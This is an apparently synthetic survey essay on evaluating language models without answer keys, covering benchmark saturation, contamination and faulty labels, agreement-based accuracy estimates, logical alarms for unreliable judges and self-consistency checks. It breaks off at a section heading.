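# Replacing human-annotated benchmarks with unsupervised evaluation of language models: prospects and limits

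## Why human-annotated benchmarks are wearing out, and what label-free evaluation is

Label-free evaluation, or unsupervised evaluation, means scoring or ranking language models without using an answer key. The established method uses a human-annotated benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with answers that people have written or checked. Developers and independent testers give every model the same questions and compare its replies with those answers. Machine-learning researchers have relied on benchmarks for decades to decide which ideas work, and companies now cite the scores when they release a model.

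Human-annotated benchmarks are becoming less useful. On many of them, the leading models score close together near the top of the scale. Test questions end up in training data, some of the recorded answers are wrong, and for the hardest tasks few people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some researchers are repairing the benchmarks or building harder ones. Others look for evidence of a model's quality without using an answer key, for example by checking whether the model contradicts itself or whether other models give the same answer.

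### How an annotated benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of test items, each with a label supplied by a person, which is either the correct answer or a judgment of quality. In MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the label is a letter. For a proof or an essay, it may be an expert's grade. A script compares a model's replies with the labels, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. Sorting models by accuracy produces a ranking.

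Labels can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone has recorded it. Measured accuracy is therefore a rate of agreement with the annotators, and it is estimated from a limited sample. If a model gets a fraction s of n items right, the standard error of that fraction is about √(s(1 − s)/n). A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, or a 95% margin of roughly 3.5 points either way, so two models three points apart on such a test may well be equally good.

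People use these scores to estimate how accurate a model is and to rank models. If wrong labels lower every model's score by two points, the accuracy estimates are wrong but the ranking is still correct. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are more dependable than accuracy estimates, using evidence from image recognition. Popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracies did not carry over even between similar datasets.

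This stability may not carry over to language models. They train on large parts of the internet, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of that material resembles the test. Language benchmarks also often average over many tasks, and Hardt points out that adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can change the order of the top models.

Which of the two aims matters depends on the decision. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford distinguishes guiding research from certifying that a system is ready for use. A laboratory choosing between two training methods mostly needs a ranking, but a hospital needs to know how often a model is wrong, because even the top-ranked model may be unsafe. Several label-free methods only rank models, so they can guide research but can't certify a system, however well they work.

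### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers tested new techniques for some years. Current methods score about 99.87%, and researchers regard it as solved.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They collected 60 text-only benchmarks, mainly from developers' own evaluation reports and highly cited papers. Twenty-three researchers recorded features such as each benchmark's age, number of items, languages, answer format, who wrote the questions and whether the test data are public. The analysis covers 14 such features. For each benchmark, the team took the five best published scores and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the noise expected in that gap.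 Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by its standard error. The index is near 1 when the five models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when the gap is wide. The team counted 0.7 and above as high saturation.

By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Age and a small number of items predicted saturation most consistently. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones in the sample were older overall, so age may still explain part of the difference. Neither keeping the test data private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from keeping it private.

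The headline figure of "nearly half" also depends partly on the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues computed the noise from the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. On a test of 10,000 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, their index is 0.70, just inside the saturated range. Yet that gap is about six ordinary standard errors wide, which clearly separates the models. When the team reran the analysis with the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order from least to most saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept their place in the study's five grades of saturation. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline figure, although large tests rank as less saturated partly because the number of items enters the formula directly.

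Even a benchmark designed to resist this process can wear out quickly. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the research organisation Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. When it was released in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of it. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on the work. The best model then scored about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as did OpenAI in its announcement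 of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The 5% and 97.6% scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Faulty problems cannot explain the rise, since a perfect model could have reached 62% on the original set even if all 19 had been unsolvable. The small size of the set matters more. Claude Fable 5, from the rival developer Anthropic, had scored 90.2% on the corrected version. On 43 problems, the gap between that score and 97.6% is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Tier 4 was therefore becoming less able to rank the top models before any of them reached the ceiling.

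How much saturation matters is open to dispute. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, discuss why it is less alarming than it seems. Akhtar and colleagues likewise call saturation neutral in itself, because if every good model passes a valid test, the models have mastered the task. They worry about cases where a single right-or-wrong score hides remaining differences between models. Someone then has to build a better test, and Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create a meaningful benchmark at the frontier.

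### Leaked questions and wrong labels

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or their answers. It often occurs alongside faulty labels, and an audit of one well-known programming benchmark shows how the two interact.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that decide whether it is accepted. The project's own developers wrote those tests, which serve as labels. To clean up the benchmark, 93 software developers had already helped select these tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three of them reviewing each task independently.

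By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had organised the original clean-up, wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

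That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could honestly pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

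Some models did pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests why. The tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, but the model recalled it from the project's release notes. To find out how much models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies over as many as 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. These results show that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. GPT-5 also had access to the solutions and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI tried to control for this by having a second model check the strongest cases.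 Still, remembering the answer is close to the only way to pass a task with an unfair test, so the faulty labels rewarded contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Access to the questions does not always inflate scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that existed then, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the problems that Epoch had held back. With so few problems the difference is not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that the model had memorised answers. Where contamination is a concern, Hardt recommends training every model briefly on the same practice material before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared.

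Wrong labels also occur outside programming. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models' answers to 5,406 MMLU questions with the official ones. They examined 69 disputed questions and found that the official answer was wrong in 63, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is just over 1% of the questions, which hardly matters for a mediocre model. But it can decide the order of leading models separated by a point or less, since a model loses credit for a correct answer when the label is wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* likewise says that flawed items in general promote weaker models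 and penalise better ones.

Language models helped find these errors. In the FrontierMath review, Epoch AI had two models flag suspicious problems, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported in May 2026 that they had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the problems one by one. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer turned out to be correct in 61 cases. When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, their answer is evidently worth considering, at least when a person makes the final decision.

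### Tasks that are too hard or too costly to label

Good labels are expensive, and they cost more for harder tasks. OpenAI's audit required more than 800 separate expert reviews to check 138 tasks. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

Research mathematics with full written proofs is even more demanding to grade. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, brought thirty expert reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University for two days in October 2026 to grade five systems on ten problems. This took up to sixty working days of expert time for at most fifty solutions. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at all ten problems cost $36. A developer who wanted to compare twenty versions of a model every week could easily afford to generate the answers but could never recruit enough experts to grade them.

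Money solves this only while there are experts who can judge the work. Hardt sees an existential problem for benchmarking once models surpass their human evaluators, because researchers then run out of ways to test new models. The graders at First Proof could still judge the work because the problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. They would have no such basis for judging a proof of several hundred pages, or advice whose quality shows only years later.

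### What label-free evaluation uses instead

An evaluation is label-free if its scoring uses no labels. Researchers often develop label-free methods on benchmarks that have labels. They compute a ranking without the labels, then use the labels to check how good the ranking is. Testing an evaluation method against a trusted reference in this way is called meta-evaluation.

Suppose a tester has a thousand new questions about tax law, a dozen models and no answer key. The tester can look for evidence in four places.

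- **A model's consistency with itself.** The tester asks the same question in two wordings, or asks about a claim and then about its negation. If the two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing any tax law. A model that repeats the same error every time passes.
- **Agreement within a pool.** The tester counts how often each model's answer matches those of the others. The reasoning is that there is one way to be right and there are many ways to be wrong, so correct answers should coincide and mistakes should scatter.
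- **The verdicts of judges.** A judge is a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Several judges whose verdicts the tester combines form a panel. This works for essays and advice, where no two answers match word for word, and it assumes that the judge can recognise quality and has no favourites.
- **The power of an answer to predict other answers.** In peer prediction an answer earns credit to the extent that knowing it helps to forecast what other models will answer. The idea is that informed answers carry information about one another and guesses do not.

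All of these methods use only model outputs as evidence, unlike automatic checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so there was no answer key. A system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The scoring used neither labels nor models' opinions, so a shared misconception could not have earned any system a point. Automatic checks are better evidence wherever they exist, but they exist for a limited range of tasks and are only as good as the rules behind them. SWE-bench Verified also scores by running code, and its problem was that people had written the wrong tests.

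### Which of the failings this cures

Label-free evaluation removes the cost of labelling and the errors that annotators make, but whatever replaces the label can also be wrong. If most models in a pool give the same false answer to a question about tax law, the majority answer acts as a wrong label that nobody wrote down and nobody can audit. The 63 bad MMLU answers were found because the models' answers could be compared with an official answer key.

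Contamination goes away only if the questions are new. A model that has memorised the answers to an old test gives them consistently and agrees with every other model that has memorised them, so old questions inflate its score under a label-free method as much as under an annotated one. Label-free evaluation helps indirectly, because questions without answers take little effort to write and a tester can use a new set each time.

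Removing labels may even make the problem of saturation worse. When every model gives the same answer to every question, agreement between models can't be used to rank them. An annotated benchmark would at least show whether the shared answers are right. The tester can switch to harder questions, which cost little without labels, but models make more mistakes on them, so the assumption that the majority is usually right becomes less reliable just as the models start to differ.

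So there is a case for repairing annotated benchmarks before abandoning them. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt says benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. His essay gives three reasons: rankings have held up better than there was reason to expect, unequal preparation for the test has a known remedy, and researchers have only recently begun to study why benchmarks work at all. Koyejo and his colleague Truong also want to work with benchmarking organisations to correct or remove faulty tests, and Epoch has started a benchmark-auditing initiative, as Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Repair fixes wrong labels, but Epoch still declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, three months after correcting it. Repair also cannot provide expert labels for tasks that no expert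 can judge.

### Frontier models and open models

A tester can use a stronger model to grade a middling one, but the only judges available for the strongest model are the model itself, a rival of about the same ability, or a weaker model. Hardt notes that judges tend to favour their own answers, and that when the judge is no stronger than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

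Stronger models exist for most open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. In the First Proof test, every solution from the one open-weight system contained major errors, and the reviewers thought it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. A tester could reasonably let a frontier model grade such a system. Judging open models by their agreement with one another is a problem because many are further-trained versions of the same few published base models, so they can inherit the same gaps and factual errors. Ten descendants of one base may outvote three independently built models on a question that the three get right. A method that counts agreement would then rank the ten higher because of their correlated errors, which are mistakes that different models share more often than chance would produce.

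## What agreement between models reveals when there is no answer key

When two models give different answers to a question that has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Complete agreement rules out far less, because the models could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a logic of unsupervised evaluation on this difference. The logic is used to work out which scores are compatible with the models' answers, without assuming anything about how good the models are or how their errors are related.

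### What logic alone can rule out

A test has ten questions, and the correct answer to each is either "a" or "b". A score sheet records three numbers: how many questions have "a" as the correct answer, how many of those a model gets right, and how many of the "b" questions it gets right. Before the tester sees any answers, 286 score sheets are possible. If the model answers "a" four times and "b" six times, then zero to four of its "a" answers and zero to six of its "b" answers may be correct. The two counts of correct answers determine how many questions have "a" as the correct answer, so only 5 × 7 = 35 score sheets remain possible.

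One of the sheets ruled out has seven "a" questions in the answer key, three of which the model got right, and one correct "b" answer. The model answered "b" six times, so the other five "b" answers must belong to "a" questions. Adding the three it got right makes eight "a" questions, which contradicts the seven on the sheet.

The 35 remaining sheets still include every total score from zero to ten, so nothing can be inferred about one model's overall accuracy from its counts alone. Comparing two models question by question does limit their possible scores. If they disagree on four of the ten questions, exactly one of them is right on each of those four, so their scores add up to at least 4 and at most 16, and they cannot both have scored 9. If they agree on all ten, they have the same score, which could be anything from zero to ten.

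A tester can turn this reasoning into an alarm for failing judges. The tester sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach it. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried this on language models that had marked 281 arithmetic answers as correct or incorrect. They required each judge to be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. Mistral Large could meet the requirement only if at most 53 answers were incorrect, which would leave at least 228 correct. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, less than half of that number, so at least one of the two was failing. The labels, which the alarm did not use, showed that both were. Mistral Large caught 26 of the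 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 of the 44 correct ones.

The 2025 paper applies the alarm to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader sees two models' replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. One grader chose model A 5 times and model B 10 times, and declared 10 ties. The other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%, but this figure is inconsistent with his counts. If the correct verdicts were 6 for A, 15 for B and 4 ties, both graders could have judged at least two-thirds of each kind correctly.

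The alarm has to go off only when the requirement is higher than two-thirds. A grader who chose A four times could then meet the requirement only if A was the correct verdict at most 5 times. Likewise, ten votes for B allow at most 14 correct B verdicts, and three ties allow at most 4 correct ties. These limits add up to 23, two short of the 25 comparisons.

The difference matters because one grader did badly. Corrada-Emmanuel found that it matched the majority of human experts on only about 14% of the pairs the experts considered ties. An alarm set at 50% would have missed this, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the graders are reliable.

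The alarm doesn't show which judge is failing, and it can't detect judges who agree on the same wrong verdicts. Comparing verdicts item by item makes it more sensitive. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two judges who each give ten votes to model A and ten ties, but never give the same verdict on the same pair. Their totals are identical and raise no alarm, although they disagree on every pair. Some comparisons may also have no correct verdict. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and logic cannot distinguish a bad judge from a question that has no settled answer.

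### What independent errors add

Estimating how accurate the models are takes a further assumption. The usual one is that they make independent errors, so that knowing one model got a question wrong does not change the chance that another got it wrong too. Consider three models answering questions with two possible answers, and suppose that each model is as accurate on the "a" questions as on the "b" questions. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies, and let a₁₂ be the share of questions on which models 1 and 2 agree. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

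a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Rearranging this gives 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The quantity 2p − 1 measures how far a model is above guessing: it is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that contain model 1 and dividing by the remaining one leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

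Every term on the right side of the formula can be counted without an answer key. If the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, models 1 and 2 agree on 0.74 of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 0.66, and models 2 and 3 on 0.62. The formula gives (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64 for model 1. The square root is 0.8, so model 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation recovers 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

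However, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates. Replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p never changes these rates, because models that are usually wrong on two-answer questions also agree with one another. The tester therefore has to assume that one particular model beats chance, and can then tell from the agreement rates whether each of the others does too.

Questions with more than two options can help distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. On two-answer questions, a pair of 70% accurate models and a pair of 30% accurate models both agree 58% of the time. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the more accurate pair agrees on 52% of questions and the less accurate pair on about 25%. This method depends on errors being spread out, and a popular misconception would lead both models to the same wrong option.

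The independence assumption causes more serious trouble. Suppose that models 2 and 3 share some errors and agree on 0.80 of the questions instead of 0.62, while everything else stays the same. The best model now comes last:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
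| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Much less than this is enough to spoil the ranking. Model 1 loses first place once models 2 and 3 agree on more than 66% of the questions. That happens when they are both wrong on just over 8% of questions, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

Sometimes the formula does produce a warning, such as an accuracy above 100% or the square root of a negative number. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, uses these impossible results to reject groups of models whose errors are too closely correlated. A tester who treats the majority answer as correct gets no such warning, because the scores always look plausible. But in the example above, the formula gives an impossible accuracy only when models 2 and 3 agree on more than 83% of the questions. When they agree on between 66% and 83%, the ranking is wrong but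 every number looks plausible.

The formula is also unstable when models are barely better than guessing, because it divides by a number close to zero. Suppose model 1 is 90% accurate and models 2 and 3 are each 55% accurate, so models 2 and 3 agree on 50.5% of questions. If the tester measures 51.5% instead, model 1's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 73%. An error of one percentage point is normal even with 2,500 questions.

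Still, agreement can track accuracy closely. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models that accept images, each in two modes, on which way the symbols on eye charts faced. Across the eight combinations, agreement with the majority answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. One combination agreed with the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while another agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. A high correlation is easier to reach when models differ this much in ability than when they are of similar quality. The study also notes a chart on which every symbol faced right. The models shared a tendency to answer "right", so agreement and accuracy would match on that chart for the wrong reason.

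### From medical records to language models

The problem of measuring errors without an answer key is much older than language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often individual observers make mistakes when they compile patient records and nobody knows the true answer. The method gives each observer a table of error rates, showing how often they report each answer when a given answer is true. If the observers are language models, one that overuses "yes" gets a different table from one that overuses "no", even if both make the same number of mistakes.

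The calculation starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates as if those answers were correct. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one observer is 90% accurate and answers "yes", two others are 70% accurate and answer "no", and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often across the questions. The odds for "yes" are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1, so the method chooses "yes" despite the majority.

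*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same procedure for machine classifiers. The procedure still assumes that observers' errors are independent given the true answer, which is often untrue in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different tests for a disease may measure the same biomarker. Torrance (1994) studied observers whose errors depend on one another and found that their estimated error rates are usually too low, while those of any independent observers in the group are too high. The table above shows this pattern, with the independent model 1 looking worse than it is.

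In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell took a more direct route, writing the agreement rate of any group of classifiers in terms of how often its members err individually and together. For two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ that are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of items, the agreement rate is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁e₂, and three classifiers are enough for the exact solution derived above. Without that assumption there are always more unknowns than equations, so many sets of error rates fit the data. Platanios and colleagues choose the set in which the errors are as close to independent as possible.

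The first test used NELL, a system that learned to sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "food". Four classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the words around it, and the results were checked against about 20,000 labelled examples in each of 15 categories. The exact solution for three classifiers, which requires independent errors, was off by 2.8 percentage points on average and gave some impossible error rates. The more flexible method was off by 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. In a second test, eight classifiers used brain scans to identify which passage of a novel a person was reading. The average error was 4.4 points, rising to 11 when only four of the classifiers were used.

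The NELL result is impressive because pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. But the classifiers were also very accurate. In three of the five categories whose results the paper plots, every error rate was below 10%, so even nine times the expected number of shared errors affected few items.

The method has no such protection when shared errors are common. In the example with models 2 and 3, it would return the same wrong accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, because it selects the solution with the least dependence and these values fit the agreement rates perfectly with none. A 2017 paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, adds logical constraints between categories as outside information. For example, if a classifier labels something as both a river and a vegetable, it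 must have made a mistake.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues go further and call the three-classifier solution incorrect. They argue that it confuses a classifier's overall error rate with its error rates on each kind of question. Suppose the correct answer to half of all questions is "yes", and two models get all of those right but wrongly answer "yes" to 40% of the others. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions overall, so the formula predicts that both will be wrong on 4%. If their errors are independent among the "no" questions, both will be wrong on 16% of those, which is 8% of the test. The formula would count the extra shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

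The algebra follows from the assumption Platanios and colleagues state, so "incorrect" is too strong. But the objection shows that this assumption is much more demanding than it looks, since two models that lean towards the same answer violate it. Corrada-Emmanuel's solution avoids the problem by using all eight ways three models can vote. These are enough to determine how common each answer is and how accurate each model is on each answer, apart from the same mirror-image ambiguity. The solution still requires the models' errors to be independent within each kind of question. On three standard datasets, the groups of classifiers that passed his screening for correlation sometimes gave estimates within 1% of the truth, but he acknowledges that even small correlations are hard to handle.

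All of these methods need answers that either match or don't. *Smoothie* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the three-way calculation to free text such as summaries. It converts each model's output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures disagreement as the average squared distance between two models' embeddings. If the models' errors are independent and centred on the ideal answer, this distance is the sum of the two models' distances from the ideal. Suppose model 1 is at distance 5 from model 2 and 6 from model 3, and models 2 and 3 are 9 apart. Model 1's distance from the ideal answer must then be (5 + 6 − 9)/2 = 1, and the others' distances are 4 and 5, so *Smoothie* ranks model 1 first. In larger pools, it averages the results over all such groups of three.

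Guha and colleagues tested Smoothie on seven tasks with two pools of small open models, one of four models and one of five. It picked the best model in 9 of the 14 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true rankings. In a broader test with 350 combinations of task and pool, it picked the best model 60% of the time and one of the best two 83% of the time. It also did about as well as labeling 50 examples and picking the model that does best on them. Smoothie's choice was better on four of the seven tasks with the weaker pool and on five with the stronger one.

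On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Smoothie's choice did slightly worse than a random pick in the weaker pool of models, which averaged 33% accuracy. In the stronger pool, which averaged 59%, its choice reached 68%. This would be expected if the method needs most answers to be close to the truth, although one task is weak evidence. The models tested were also far weaker than today's, so the results do not show how well Smoothie would separate frontier models that answer most questions correctly.

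### Later work on errors that are not independent

Larger pools of models allow a partial check of the independence assumption. Four models give six pairwise agreement rates but have only four unknown accuracies, which leaves two equations for the check. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the multiplicative pattern that independent errors create across a pool to estimate every accuracy efficiently. If the observed answers do not fit this pattern, the assumption does not hold. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends starting with a statistical model that assumes independence, looking for correlations it leaves unexplained, and only then moving to models that include links between judges.

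Several recent methods account for particular kinds of dependence between judgments. *CARE* (2026) adds further hidden factors because something other than quality may influence several judges' scores in the same way, and a method with only one hidden factor can mistake that influence for quality. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adds one parameter for cases where testers ask one model the same question repeatedly, since treating the repeated answers as independent makes the estimated error rates too low and the margins of error too narrow. The mirror-image problem remains, however, because the method reverses the ranking if the model accepts wrong items at least as often as right ones.

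Dawid and Skene's own method has had mixed results with language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it did about as well as a simple majority vote. *AGORA* (2026) instead uses a model that estimates each judge's reliability and pools evidence across aspects of quality. Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to match its accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold. *AGORA*'s method also matched human ratings better than other standard methods did on 100 random sets of judges, but according to the paper, it inherits any bias that all the judges share.

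No analysis of the answers alone can remove such a bias. Suppose every model has learned the same false answer to a tenth of the questions and otherwise makes independent errors. Their agreement rates are then exactly those of independent models on a test whose answer key marks those false answers as correct, so all the spare equations still hold.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result that lets the errors of a panel of judges depend on one another in any way. They show that the panel's yes-or-no verdicts alone are compatible with "yes" being true for any share of the items, from 0 to 100%, because judges whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth could have produced the same data. If the verdicts are about whether a model's answers are correct, that share is the model's accuracy. Assuming that judges say "yes" at least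 as often when it is true as when it is false does not narrow the range, because the two rates could still be equal.

Outside knowledge of the judges' error rates narrows the range of possible accuracies. Suppose a panel approves 30% of a model's answers, and the tester knows from labelled examples that it approves at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 90% of wrong ones. The model's accuracy must then lie between 22% and 33%. Recording which judge gave which verdict, instead of only counting votes, also helps. When Chen and colleagues did this with three language models that labelled toxic text, and used what they knew about each model's reliability, the range of possible values shrank by about half.

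## Testing whether a model contradicts itself

A tester who doesn't know the answer to a question may still know how the answer should change when the question changes. Nobody knows whether Argentina will win the next World Cup, but the probabilities that it will and that it won't must add up to 100%. A consistency check uses such knowledge to test whether a model's answers contradict each other, so it needs only one model, unlike methods that compare several models' answers.

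### How the check works

The tester starts with an unlabelled question, such as "Can a landlord deduct the full cost of a new roof in one year?", and changes it in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "May a landlord write off a new roof entirely in a single year?" | The answer stays the same |
| Negation | "Is it false that a landlord can deduct the full cost in one year?" | The answer flips |
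| Irrelevant text | "The landlord owns two cats." | The answer stays the same |
| Swapped order | "No" comes before "yes" in the list of options | The choice stays the same |

The tester gives the model the two versions in separate conversations, so that the model cannot copy its first answer, and checks whether the replies are consistent. The violation rate is the share of pairs with inconsistent replies.

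Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's weather:

- Model A gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. The total is 120%, so at least one forecast is wrong.
- Model B gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain. The total is 100%, but if the true chance of rain is 20%, both forecasts are 70 points off.

Model A's two errors must add up to at least 20 points, whatever the true chance of rain. For yes-or-no questions, the violation rate also limits accuracy, just as disagreement between two models limits their scores. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs must have an accuracy between 10% and 90%.

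A violation proves an error only if the change has the effect the tester expects. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 checks on three models, using 36 kinds of change. Software engineers call this approach, which dates from 1998, "metamorphic testing". The average violation rate was 18%, and according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which summarises the same work, it reached 80% for some kinds of change. But when the team examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, largely because language is ambiguous and a small edit can alter the meaning. If that share held throughout, the real rate of contradiction would be about 11%.

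A model's answers also vary when it gets exactly the same question twice, but rewording the question has a larger effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two effects in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In 11 of them, the model switched between right and wrong more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For example, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the small open model Qwen-3 8B switched in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings and 6.6% of comparisons between repeats. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so it had little room to switch.

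### The proposals of 2023

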